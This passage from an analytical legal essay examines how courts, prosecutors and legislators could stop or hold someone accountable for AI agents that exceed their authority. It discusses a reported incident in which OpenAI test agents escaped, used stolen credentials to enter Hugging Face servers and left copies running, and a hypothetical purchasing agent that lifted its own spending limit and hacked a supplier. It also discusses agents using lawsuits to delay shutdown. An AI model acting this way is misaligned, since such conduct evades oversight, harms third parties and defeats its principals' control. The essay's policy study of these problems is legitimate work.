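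Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar shows that a supplier can contest an order that stops its customers' work. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. Hornbeck, which supplied ships to the rigs and lost work when they stopped, sued. Perez recounts that the district court blocked what it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. On that reasoning, an order to stop one model because of what its agents had done would be easier to defend than an order to stop every frontier model.

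Hornbeck gained little from its victory. The department withdrew the moratorium and issued a second one with the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt and awarded more than $500,000 in legal fees, but an appeals court reversed that decision because the injunction covered only the first moratorium. Deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, although the disaster probably caused some of this. A judge reviewing an AI shutdown would also need power over replacement orders, or officials could reissue whatever the court had struck down.

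If the government ordered a halt to the purchasing agent's model, the developer could sue as the target of the order, and the manufacturer probably could as a customer with late deliveries, but the agent could not. In March 2026 a Vermont man, Seth Brunell, asked a court to stop OpenAI from updating its software because he said the update would harm or lose four entities he had met in it, named Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember. The Vermont Superior Court denied the request in *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026). The judge noted that Brunell had skipped several questions, including whether the entities existed as autonomous beings, whether they had rights that outweighed OpenAI's control of its own software, and whether they could appoint him to represent them. Even without those questions, a person generally cannot sue over somebody else's rights. Brunell's own claimed loss was a stream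 of income, which money could replace.

The law could change to let AI systems sue, since corporations and ships can already be parties to a lawsuit. In a 2004 case brought in the name of the world's whales and dolphins, a federal appeals court said that the Constitution does not prevent Congress from letting animals sue, but that Congress had not done so. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Such laws make practical sense for a power-seeking agent, because an agent that could sue would have a lawful way to delay its own shutdown, and its developer or deployer can already tell a judge about any harm the shutdown would do.

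## Who can be prosecuted when an AI system exceeds its authority?

Prosecutors cannot charge an AI system with a crime. They can charge a person or a company, but usually only one that meant to do wrong. If an AI agent does something that would be criminal for a human and nobody intended it, as seems to have happened in the July attack on Hugging Face, there may be no one to prosecute. By early December 2026 no prosecutor was known to have charged anyone over that attack or the other break-ins that AI developers disclosed during the year.

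### Why not charge the AI system?

American criminal laws typically punish "whoever" does something, a word that covers individuals and companies but not software. An AI system also has no money to pay a fine and cannot be imprisoned.

Legislators could allow AI systems themselves to be prosecuted. American courts have convicted companies, which have no mind or body, for more than a century. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argued in 2010 that an AI system that meets every element of an offence should be directly liable for it. He suggested equivalents for the usual sentences, such as deletion for the death penalty and a fixed period out of use for prison. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch argued that convicting an AI system could condemn a wrong that nobody else answers for, and could deter the people who build and use such systems. But they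 concluded that punishing AI is not justified, because it would require radical legal changes, and smaller changes to the laws that apply to people would work better.

That conclusion seems right, especially for power-seeking agents. The useful part of a criminal sentence would be the shutdown, which the manufacturer can impose on its purchasing agent without proving anything beyond reasonable doubt. A trial would give the agent a defence lawyer and grounds for delaying the shutdown. Deterrence could also backfire, since a system that responded to the threat of deletion might do so by hiding its conduct better. The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks, because a fine takes money from a company's owners, who can then replace its managers, whereas a developer can retrain a model without waiting for a verdict.

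### The hacking law, element by element

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking sue, and it is also the main federal criminal law against hacking. The offence closest to the July attack is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and so obtaining information from a "protected computer". That term covers almost any computer connected to the internet.

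| Element | The July attack |
|---|---|
| A person or company | OpenAI qualifies, but its agents don't |
| Access to a computer | The agents entered Hugging Face's servers, and a prosecutor would have to attribute that to OpenAI |
| No authorisation | Clear, since the agents used other people's credentials |
| Information from a protected computer | Clear, since the agents read five customer datasets |
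| Intent | No public evidence that any employee meant the agents to get in |

The case fails on the last element, intent. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, notes that a human who knowingly broke in like this would be committing a crime, whereas an agent may be pursuing its assigned goal by methods that exceed its authority. According to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, a company's guilt normally depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees. Some courts have combined what several employees knew to establish a company's knowledge, but this doesn't establish a purpose that none of them had.

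Carelessness alone is not enough to convict someone under the Act. Other parts of the Act punish a person who causes damage recklessly, or even without fault, but only if that person intentionally accessed a computer. An engineer does not intentionally access a computer by leaving a security hole in a test environment.

Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI, and how the attack differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the worm in 1988. It spread much faster than he had planned and disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he intended the worm to enter computers he had no right to use, even though he didn't intend the damage. OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside the test, so on the public evidence it lacked the intent on which Morris's conviction rested.

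More evidence could change that. California's attorney general has brought a civil suit accusing OpenAI of deliberately testing risky models in an insecure environment and ignoring warning signs. According to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report on the complaint in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had disclosed only 27 cases. A prosecutor might use such a history to argue wilful blindness, the rule that people can count as knowing a fact if they thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The prosecutor would probably focus on the decision to restart the tests on 7 July. But OpenAI says its response leaders had not yet understood what the agents were doing, and knowing that agents sometimes escape is not the same as intending them to break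 into another company.

In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects the next company in this position to find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the consequences. That will probably help victims suing for negligence more than it helps prosecutors. The same is true of a comparison by Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, who says in Boston 25 News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that a tiger's owner is responsible for failing to lock its cage. If Congress agrees, it could make it a crime to recklessly test or run a dangerous AI system, which would fit the July events much better than a law about intentional hacking.

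### What the Perplexity ruling decided

On 4 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled in a civil case about AI agents and the hacking law. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional Assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if it had identified itself, but Perplexity declined to make it do so. In March a trial judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, and the appeals court cancelled it.

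The decision depended on how the product works. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the Assistant sends pictures of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

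The judges also relied on lenity, the principle that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary people who shop with an AI browser. The digital-rights group EFF, whose brief the court praised, adds that large companies often use the Act to threaten smaller ones that make useful tools. These are good reasons not to stretch the Act to cover every unwelcome agent, although it applies much more clearly to an agent that steals passwords than to one that compares prices.

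The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its complaint. At a November hearing, the trial judge indicated that a claim about what Perplexity's own employees had done might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). On 1 December the judge dismissed part of the complaint but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

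None of this settles what happens when an agent breaks in on its own initiative. The court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and in its case a user had asked the Assistant to go to Amazon. Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to go to Hugging Face, and they did not go through a customer's browser to reach the servers they entered. Ropes & Gray thinks the result might be different for an agent that contacts another company's servers directly.

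The "tool" reasoning might even help a prosecutor. If an agent is a tool, its access is its operator's, and the operator in July was OpenAI. The prosecutor would still have to prove intent, which the Ninth Circuit did not address because Amazon's case had already failed on access.

### Developer, deployer or user

Suppose again that the purchasing agent has broken into a supplier's ordering system. The easiest person to prosecute would be a buyer at the manufacturer who told the agent to do it. The agent would then be a hacking tool like any other. The manufacturer might also be guilty if the buyer was acting on its behalf.

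If nobody told the agent to break in, the manufacturer's position depends on what it knows. At first, it has only given a lawful instruction to reduce late deliveries. But suppose the supplier writes to say that the agent is in its system and must leave, and the manufacturer lets the agent continue. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts an earlier Ninth Circuit case, Facebook v. Power Ventures, in which the court found that a company acted without authorisation when it kept using Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. The supplier's letter would also make it much harder for the manufacturer to deny intent.

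The developer of the underlying model is further from the act, because it sold a general-purpose product and may never have heard of the supplier. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create rogue models intending to commit a crime, not people who lawfully create something that a criminal then alters. That policy would not cover careless developers, including any whose agents escape from a test.

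Florida is testing how far a developer's responsibility extends when a user commits a crime. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and later expanded it to cover possible criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The investigation concerns a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. In the hours before the shooting, he allegedly asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and how many victims it usually takes to attract media attention (WPTV, *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*). OpenAI says it identified his account after the shooting and gave the information to the police.

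A person who helps with a crime can be guilty of it, but generally only if they intend the crime to happen. It would be very hard to show that anyone at OpenAI intended a shooting. In September Uthmeier proposed a law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*), which suggests that he also sees limits in the present law. The Florida case is about a person misusing a chatbot, so it would offer little guidance on an agent that takes power for itself.

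Other states are investigating the Hugging Face attack itself. Delaware's justice department has served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). Alabama has also sent one, under consumer-protection law, according to *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala). Documents from these inquiries could show what OpenAI's staff knew, even if the inquiries lead only to civil penalties.

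### Who decides to prosecute?

In the United States, public prosecutors decide whether to bring a charge, and a victim cannot make them do so. In Linda R.S. v. Richard D. (1973), the mother of a child born outside marriage wanted Texas to prosecute the father for not supporting the child, but Texas applied its law only to the parents of children born in marriage. The Supreme Court held that she had no standing, because a private citizen has no legally recognised interest in whether the state prosecutes somebody else. It added that a prosecution might put the father in jail without getting the child any support. Hugging Face would also lack standing if it asked a judge to order a prosecution of OpenAI. Even if prosecutors did convict an executive, that would not necessarily stop an AI agent.

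A victim can still try more than one prosecutor, because states have their own computer-crime laws. The argument for letting officials decide whether to prosecute is that criminal charges are too dangerous to leave to a competitor or an angry customer. But officials may not want to prosecute a company their government depends on. Elected state prosecutors reduce that risk a little, though they too have political reasons for choosing their targets.

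In England, anyone can start a criminal case, but a magistrates' court can refuse to issue a summons, some offences require an official's consent, and the Director of Public Prosecutions can take over a private case and end it. A company like Hugging Face could therefore start a prosecution that the authorities had neglected. It would face the same difficulty in proving intent, because the offence of unauthorised access under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the defendant to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. It would also lack police powers to search for the developer's logs.

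The Post Office privately prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches for theft and false accounting, relying on records from its faulty Horizon computer system. An AI company with exclusive access to an agent's logs could do similar harm if it tried to blame a user for what the agent had done.

### Legal duties for agents

Scholars at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law even if their users tell them to. But as LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains, an AI system cannot currently violate the law because the law places duties only on persons. The scholars would make agents "legal actors", with legal duties but no rights.

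A simpler approach would treat an agent's act as illegal if it would be illegal for a human to do the same thing. This needs no new legal category and works well enough for a break-in with stolen passwords. LawAI expects it to work less well as agents do things that humans can't, such as copying themselves or erasing their own memory. It also cannot handle laws written only for AI. If Congress forbade agents to copy their own weights to another computer, for instance, no human could break that law.

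Somebody would still have to enforce the duties, and an agent without rights or property has nothing to forfeit. LawAI argues for holding the people behind the agent liable. Under a doctrine called respondeat superior, an employer is liable for an employee's conduct on the job only if the employee has committed a legal wrong. If agents had duties, a court could find that the purchasing agent had wronged the supplier and make the manufacturer pay.

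American criminal law uses the same doctrine to convict companies, so legislators could perhaps extend it to prosecutions and close the gap over intent. Courts would then need a way to decide what an agent intended. LawAI accepts that laws about mental states may need new doctrines for AI. Messages like those the July agents exchanged would be useful evidence, but they are not always reliable, and a court could convict a careful company because of a misleading sentence. A defence for companies that took reasonable precautions would reduce that risk.

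The same public prosecutors would decide whether to bring those cases. In practice, most enforcement would have to happen earlier, when the developer trains the agent. That training would have to be robust, since one of the July agents recognised that it lacked authorisation and still went ahead when another agent told it to. Even a law-abiding agent could take power that no law forbids. The purchasing agent broke the firm's rule when it raised its own spending limit, but it may not have broken a criminal law.

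### While the system is still running

Criminal investigators can act before anyone is convicted. A judge can let them seize a server if there is probable cause that it holds evidence of a crime. A warrant may be easiest to get while nobody knows that the intruder is an AI system, because a break-in with stolen credentials looks like the work of a human criminal. Once it turns out that no human intended the break-in, the owner of the server can argue that there was no crime. The agent may also be running on other servers, including some that an American warrant does not cover.

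The threat of prosecution is most effective against a company that knows what its agent is doing and profits from it. A formal warning from a prosecutor would make it risky for the company to keep the agent running, even for a day. If the company were later convicted, a federal court could put it on probation for up to five years and require it to change how it supervises its agents.

The threat of prosecution cannot deter a company that is unaware of the problem, and it may discourage a company from looking for one, since what its staff find could become evidence of intent. The threat would probably have made little difference in July, because OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until after Hugging Face had locked them out.

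## Who may act against people and organisations that seize power?

Prosecutors usually have to prove that somebody meant to do wrong. Other branches of law can take power away from people and organisations without convicting anyone, and sometimes without proof of harm. These laws apply to officials who have no legal right to their posts, companies that exceed their charters, monopolists, anti-democratic parties and insurrectionists. Most of these laws restrict who may bring a case, but ancient Athens let any citizen prosecute an attempt to overthrow the democracy.

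| Law | Forbidden conduct | Proof required | Who may bring the case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quo warranto | Holding a public office or privilege without right | Traditionally, the holder must show a valid title | Attorney general; private people only with permission or a personal claim to the office | Removal |
| Limits on corporate powers | Business that the company's charter doesn't allow | The act and the terms of the charter | Attorney general, shareholders, or the company against its own officers | Order to stop, or loss of the charter |
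| Monopolisation (US) | Gaining or keeping a monopoly by anticompetitive means, or attempting to | Market power and the conduct; for an attempt, the conduct, intent and a dangerous probability of success | Federal agencies, states, and private parties with the right kind of injury | Injunction, break-up, triple damages, occasionally prison |
| Party ban (Germany) | Working to undermine or abolish the democratic order | Aims, systematic action and a possibility of success | Either chamber of parliament or the federal government | Dissolution |
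| Disqualification for insurrection (US) | Insurrection by someone who had sworn to support the Constitution | Participation in the insurrection, or help for it | States for their own offices; disputed for federal ones | Bar from office |
| Prosecution in Athens | Trying to overthrow the democracy | Whatever persuaded a majority of the jurors | Any citizen | Often death |

### Officials without a valid title

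Quo warranto, Latin for "by what warrant", is a legal action that requires someone who holds a public office or privilege to show where they got it. English law at first treated seizing an office as a crime, so only the king's lawyers could bring a case. In 1710 Parliament let private individuals start proceedings over certain town offices if a court agreed, and the action became a way to settle which of two claimants should have a post.

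Government lawyers still get the first chance to sue under the version that Congress wrote for Washington, DC. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Newman v. United States ex rel. Frizzell* (1915) concerned Oliver Newman, a newspaper correspondent whom the president had appointed as one of the city's commissioners. The law required commissioners to have lived in the city for the previous three years. Newman had rented an apartment there in 1910 but spent months elsewhere covering the 1912 election. William Frizzell, a local taxpayer, asked the attorney general and the district attorney to challenge the appointment, and both refused. He then got a judge's permission to sue in the government's name and persuaded a jury that Newman didn't qualify.

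The Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case because Frizzell was the wrong person to bring it. Private people could sue if the government's lawyers and the court agreed. If the lawyers refused, only someone with "an interest in the office itself" could go ahead, such as an official whom the new holder had unlawfully displaced. The justices feared that any taxpayer could otherwise harass any federal officer in Washington throughout the officer's term. They acknowledged that five or six states had opened such suits to anybody.

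Newman therefore kept a post that a jury thought he had no right to hold. The attorney general had an obvious reason for refusing to act, because he worked for the president who had appointed Newman. He may also have had a good reason, since a Senate committee had heard the same objection and recommended Newman anyway. The Court didn't examine the refusal, because the law left the decision to the officials' discretion.

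### Companies that exceed their charters

Nineteenth-century companies had only the powers that a legislature or a charter gave them, and a state could challenge a company that went further through a quo warranto action. In *State of Illinois ex rel. Hunt v. Illinois Cent. R. Co*, decided by the federal Circuit Court for the Northern District of Illinois in 1888, the state's attorney general tried to stop a railroad from exercising certain privileges and controlling certain land. The railroad answered that the legislature had granted it the land and could not constitutionally take it back. In related litigation four years later, the US Supreme Court held that Illinois could revoke its grant of the lake bed off Chicago, because a state may not permanently give up control of a harbour.

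Ohio's attorney general used the same action against Standard Oil of Ohio, which had handed control of its business to a group of trustees in New York. In 1892 the state's supreme court found that the company had no power to do this and ordered it to leave the trust. The order had little effect on the wider business. Its owners reorganised under New Jersey law, which let one company hold shares in others, and the group survived until the federal government broke it up in 1911.

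Charter limits on what a company may do rarely matter today because most charters allow any lawful business. Where a limit remains, Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, lets only three parties rely on it: a shareholder who wants to prevent the act, the company when it sues its own officers, and the attorney general. A customer or competitor can't sue just because the company has exceeded its charter.

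### Monopolies

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies, forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by anticompetitive conduct, such as making suppliers refuse to deal with its rivals. A monopoly is legal if the company wins every customer with a better product.

A firm can also break the law by attempting to get a monopoly, but this is harder to prove. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), Shirley and Larry McQuillan had lost their business as regional distributors of products made from sorbothane, a shock-absorbing material. They sued Spectrum, another distributor, among others. According to the Court, one of Spectrum's owners was the son of the manufacturer's president. The lower courts held Spectrum liable without evidence of what the relevant market was or how much power Spectrum had in it.

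The justices unanimously reversed that decision. A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant specifically intended to monopolise a market and had a dangerous probability of succeeding. Unfair conduct may be enough to show intent, but proving the probability of success requires evidence about the market and the defendant's power in it. The justices were cautious because every firm wants its rivals' customers, so ordinary competition looks a lot like an attempt at monopoly.

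Lawyers disagree about how much intent adds. A 2008 Department of Justice report, which the department withdrew the next year, mentions courts that found intent vague and a distraction from the conduct's effect on competition. It also quotes a legal treatise that would accept "the use of prohibited means" as sufficient evidence of intent, which would make separate evidence, such as a chief executive's emails, unnecessary.

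Private parties can sue under antitrust law, as the government can, but only over harms the law is meant to prevent. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat, Inc.* (1977), bowling centres sued Brunswick, a big equipment manufacturer that had bought rival centres when they failed to pay their debts. The plaintiffs' real complaint was that the failing centres would otherwise have closed and left them more customers. According to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Who Can Sue Under the Antitrust Laws?*, they may have suffered, but not from a harm that antitrust law covers. They had lost money because there was more competition. The U.S. Supreme Court (1986) later applied the same requirement to private plaintiffs who want an injunction, in a case about a meat packer that feared a rival's merger would reduce its profits. Government lawyers don't have to show this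 kind of harm, so a competitor's self-interested complaint can still lead the government to investigate.

### Party bans in Germany

Germany's constitution allows a ban on a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order", meaning human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Germany wrote this rule after the Nazis used elections on their way to dictatorship. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Types of proceedings*, only that court can ban a party, and only the Bundestag (the elected chamber of parliament), the Bundesrat (which represents the state governments) or the federal government can apply for a ban. Six of the eight judges on the panel must agree. The court has banned two parties, a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

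The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) describe a party ban as democracy's "sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one". An application to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) began in 2001 and failed on procedural grounds. Theil (2017) explains in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order* that the intelligence service had informants in the party's leadership. The court could hardly judge the party's conduct fairly if the state had helped to shape it. Before the second application, officials had to show that they had deactivated these informants.

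The second application failed too, even though the court agreed with most of it. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), the NPD wanted to replace the constitution with an authoritarian state based on ethnic descent, and worked systematically towards that. But the court found no sign that it might succeed. The party had fewer than 6,000 members and one seat in the European Parliament, and in more than fifty years it had never established itself in a state parliament. The judges required "specific and weighty indications" that success was at least possible, and dropped a rule from the Communist Party case under which a party with no chance of success could still be banned. They left intimidation and violence by NPD members to the police and the criminal courts.

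Under this test, the court can ban a party before it poses a specific danger, and without weighing whether a ban would be proportionate. Germany added a milder measure in 2017. The court can now cut off an anti-constitutional party's public funding without finding that the party might succeed, and in 2024 it did this to the NPD, by then called Die Heimat, for six years.

Alternative for Germany (AfD) presents the opposite difficulty. It is the second-largest party in the Bundestag, so it is large enough to ban, but the other parties disagree about whether its aims and conduct justify a ban. In the Deutschlandfunk radio report *Verpflichtung aus der Verfassung* (2026), Thuringia's interior minister calls applying for a ban a constitutional duty, though he isn't certain the application would succeed. Alexander Dobrindt, the federal interior minister, wants to beat the party by governing well,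 according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. Germany's domestic intelligence service classified the whole party as extremist in May 2025, but in February 2026 a Cologne court largely granted the AfD's request for interim relief. The main hearing begins in March 2027.

More than a million people have signed a petition asking officials to examine a ban on the AfD, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Mehr als eine Million Unterschriften für Prüfung von AfD-Verbot* (2026). Only three bodies have the right to apply for a ban, and *Kommt Bewegung in die Debatte um ein AfD-Verbotsverfahren?*, by Henzler and Steinke, reports that all three are hesitating. Waiting may be wise while the Cologne case is undecided, but it is also risky. In early December, Saxony-Anhalt's parliament was about to vote on an AfD candidate for state premier. If the party governs a state, it gets votes in the Bundesrat, one of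 the three bodies that could apply to ban it. Because a party can be banned only if it has a prospect of success, there is a limited period when it is strong enough to be banned but not yet strong enough to obstruct the application.

The Bayerische Staatszeitung also describes smaller precautions that officials have taken. Germany's interior ministers now need 13 of 16 votes for joint decisions, rather than unanimity, so a single AfD minister could not block them. The Bundestag has approved a bill that would restrict intelligence-sharing with a state if there is evidence of serious danger to vital security interests. Neither step requires proof that the party is unconstitutional.

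### Disqualification for insurrection

After the American Civil War, the Fourteenth Amendment barred certain rebels from public office. Section 3 applies to people who swore as officials to support the Constitution and then engaged in insurrection or helped its enemies. The text doesn't require a criminal conviction or specify who decides whether someone is disqualified.

Six Colorado voters relied on section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment in 2023 to try to keep Donald Trump off the state's presidential primary ballot because of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Many similar suits failed on jurisdictional grounds (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In Colorado, a trial judge heard evidence for five days and found that Trump had engaged in insurrection, but left him on the ballot, ruling that section 3 didn't cover the presidency. Colorado's supreme court disagreed by four votes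 to three and ordered his removal.

In *Trump v. Anderson* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed a Colorado ruling that barred Donald Trump from the state's presidential primary ballot for engaging in insurrection. The Court held that states may disqualify people from state office but not from federal office. It reasoned that states might apply different standards of proof to the same events, so a candidate could be eligible in one state and barred in another. The Court did not decide whether Trump had engaged in insurrection.

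The justices divided over who can enforce section 3 against federal officials. The majority said that Congress must first set a procedure by law. Congress did so in 1870, when it told federal prosecutors to remove disqualified officials through quo warranto, but later repealed that law. A criminal statute against insurrection remains, and a conviction under it brings disqualification. Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson objected that the Constitution's other disqualifications, such as the limit of two presidential terms, need no extra legislation. They also pointed out that section 3 lets Congress lift a disqualification by a two-thirds vote of each house. That requirement would make little sense if a simple majority could achieve the same result by never passing an enforcement law.

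Justice Barrett thought the Court should not have addressed the question. The vote on that question looks like five to four, but the ABA Journal reports that the election-law scholar Rick Hasen counts it as six to three, because Barrett joined a passage about the limits on such legislation.

The objection to the majority's view is that a disqualification nobody can enforce gives little protection. The argument for the majority's view is that removing a leading presidential candidate affects millions of voters, so a few state officials shouldn't decide it alone. The decision is much simpler for state offices. In 2022 three New Mexico residents used their state's quo warranto law to remove a county commissioner who had joined the crowd at the Capitol. That law gives private people more freedom to bring such a case than Congress gave Frizzell.

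### Open prosecution in Athens

Athens had no public prosecutor. From the fifth century BC, any citizen could use a procedure called *eisangelia* to accuse someone before the Assembly or the Council of trying to overthrow the democracy. Only adult men with the right parentage were citizens, so most of the population was excluded. The Assembly or a jury of several hundred decided the case, and the penalty was often death. After an oligarchic coup in 411 BC, the Athenians also decreed that anybody could kill a person who overthrew the democracy. They had good reason to spread the power so widely, because plotters who captured a single prosecutor's office could have protected themselves from everyone else.

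The danger was that people used the procedure against enemies and over trifles. In most other public cases, a prosecutor who won less than a fifth of the jury's votes paid a fine of 1,000 drachmas, but someone who brought an *eisangelia* originally risked nothing. The orator Hypereides, defending a client, complained that citizens now faced this charge for hiring out flute-players above the legal price. He was hardly neutral, but the Athenians apparently agreed that there was a problem, because by about 330 BC they had extended the fine to these cases while keeping the right to prosecute open.

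### Forbidden means or forbidden ambition?

Most of these laws concern how somebody gets or keeps power, and none of them makes it an offence to want it. A politician may hope to be president, and a company may hope to have no competitors. Quo warranto doesn't involve motives. Under the Sherman Act, intent matters only together with anticompetitive conduct, and section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment requires an insurrection.

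The German rule fits this pattern badly. A party can face a ban for pursuing its aims through leaflets and elections, which are lawful for everyone else. The 2017 judgment narrows the rule by requiring systematic action and a possibility of success, but the case for a ban still depends mainly on the party's aims.

Other rules limit power even when nobody has done anything wrong. A president must leave after two terms, even after behaving perfectly. The merger law behind the *Brunswick* case lets a court stop a purchase that may substantially lessen competition, even if the buyer has done nothing improper. Athenians could ostracise a man, voting to send him away for ten years without accusing him of anything. Plutarch writes that when the rivals Alcibiades and Nicias each faced ostracism, they combined their supporters and had a third politician sent away instead. Such limits seem to work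 best when they apply to everybody in advance, as a term limit does, and worst when a crowd chooses the target.

Limits on who may act seem to depend less on timing than on how many people a mistaken or malicious case could hurt. Party bans are good evidence for the common view that the law lets fewer people act where acting early is dangerous, since they come before the harm and have only three possible applicants. But merger law also acts early, and private parties can use it if they have the right kind of injury. Quo warranto and section 3 both restrict who may act against federal officials, even though quo warranto deals with someone already in office and section 3 with an insurrection that has already happened. The judges worried about harassment in quo warranto cases and about inconsistent results across the country under section 3.

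Restricting access is also dangerous because the few people allowed to act may not want to. This problem appears in different forms in Newman's case, the AfD debate and section 3. It would also arise with an AI system if only its developer or a government that depended on the system could order a stop.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

The manufacturer's purchasing agent removed its own $10,000 spending limit. Quo warranto suits this case because it concerns the grant of authority and doesn't require proof of harm or intent. Somebody has to show who approved the change, and the person to ask is the finance director, not the agent. If nobody at the firm gave permission, the agent has no right to spend more than $10,000, however well it has spent the money.

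The history of corporate charters suggests how this test could fail. Once companies could write charters that allowed any lawful business, almost nothing they did exceeded them. A firm that tells its agent to do "whatever is needed" to reduce late deliveries will have the same trouble showing that the agent went too far. The Illinois case shows that a grant also needs to be revocable, and a firm can ensure this by keeping the power to withdraw its agent's permissions.

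The attempt rules are useful when an agent has not yet gained much power. If investigators could treat the use of forbidden means as evidence of intent, they would not have to establish an AI system's goals. The triggers in the AI Kill Switch Act mostly work this way, since concealment or interference with a shutdown counts without proof that it would probably succeed. The FRONTIER Act's "imminent catastrophic risk" standard is closer to the German test and would likewise leave little time between acting too early and acting too late.

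### Where it fails

The legal procedures are far too slow to stop something like the July attack on Hugging Face, which was over within days. The German court took more than three years to decide the second NPD application. The Colorado case, though quick for a constitutional dispute, took about six months from first filing to final ruling. A court could review a stop afterwards or rule on a long-running problem, but somebody else would have to act first.

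A person removed from office loses the powers that came with it, but an AI system stopped in one place may still be running in others. The nearest parallel is Standard Oil's move to New Jersey, which took lawyers years. German law forbids anyone to set up a substitute for a banned party, and a stop order for an AI system could similarly cover copies and closely related versions, such as the one OpenAI found still running on 29 July. Copies would be harder to find than a substitute party, which has to recruit members and campaign in public. A copied model needs only a suitable computer, and its new operator may live in another country.

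The third difference is that an AI system has no legal rights of its own. Germany tolerates an extremist party that has no chance of gaining power partly because its members have political rights, and American law protects officials from constant lawsuits partly because voters or a president chose them. Punishing people for ambition alone would also threaten everyone's freedom of thought. None of these reasons protects the purchasing agent, so its developer may retrain it because of a suspected goal, before it does anything wrong.

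That makes a low threshold easier to justify for an AI system than for a political party, but the people who use the system still have rights, including free speech. If legislators ever gave AI systems rights, those would count too. For now, requiring the danger to be more than a remote possibility, as in the NPD case, makes sense for an order that takes a model away from millions of people, but not for one that resets a single agent's spending limit to $10,000.

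## How should the power to stop an AI system be divided?

Members of Congress who agree that AI systems need a kill switch disagree about who should hold it. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A bill from John Kennedy, a Republican senator, would also require a switch but leave it mainly with developers, according to Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026). The Hungarian newspaper points out that the first approach would give the government great power over private companies, while the second would rely on developers who are competing to build ever more capable models. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, call it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. They cite a poll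 in which half of American adults said AI development should pause. The poll is good evidence of public worry, but it doesn't show whom people would trust with the switch.

The power to stop an AI system probably shouldn't be divided the same way for every kind of stop. Needlessly resetting the purchasing agent's spending limit would delay a few orders, while needlessly withdrawing the model behind it would deprive thousands of businesses of a service they rely on.

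### How sure does anyone need to be?

Suppose there is a probability p that an AI system is dangerous. Let S be the cost of stopping it needlessly and L the loss from failing to stop it when the danger is real. Letting the system run costs p × L on average, and stopping it costs (1 − p) × S. Stopping is therefore the better choice when

p > S / (S + L)

This assumes that the stop works and that L is the loss it would prevent minus the loss it would cause. Nobody has reliable figures for either quantity, so the numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

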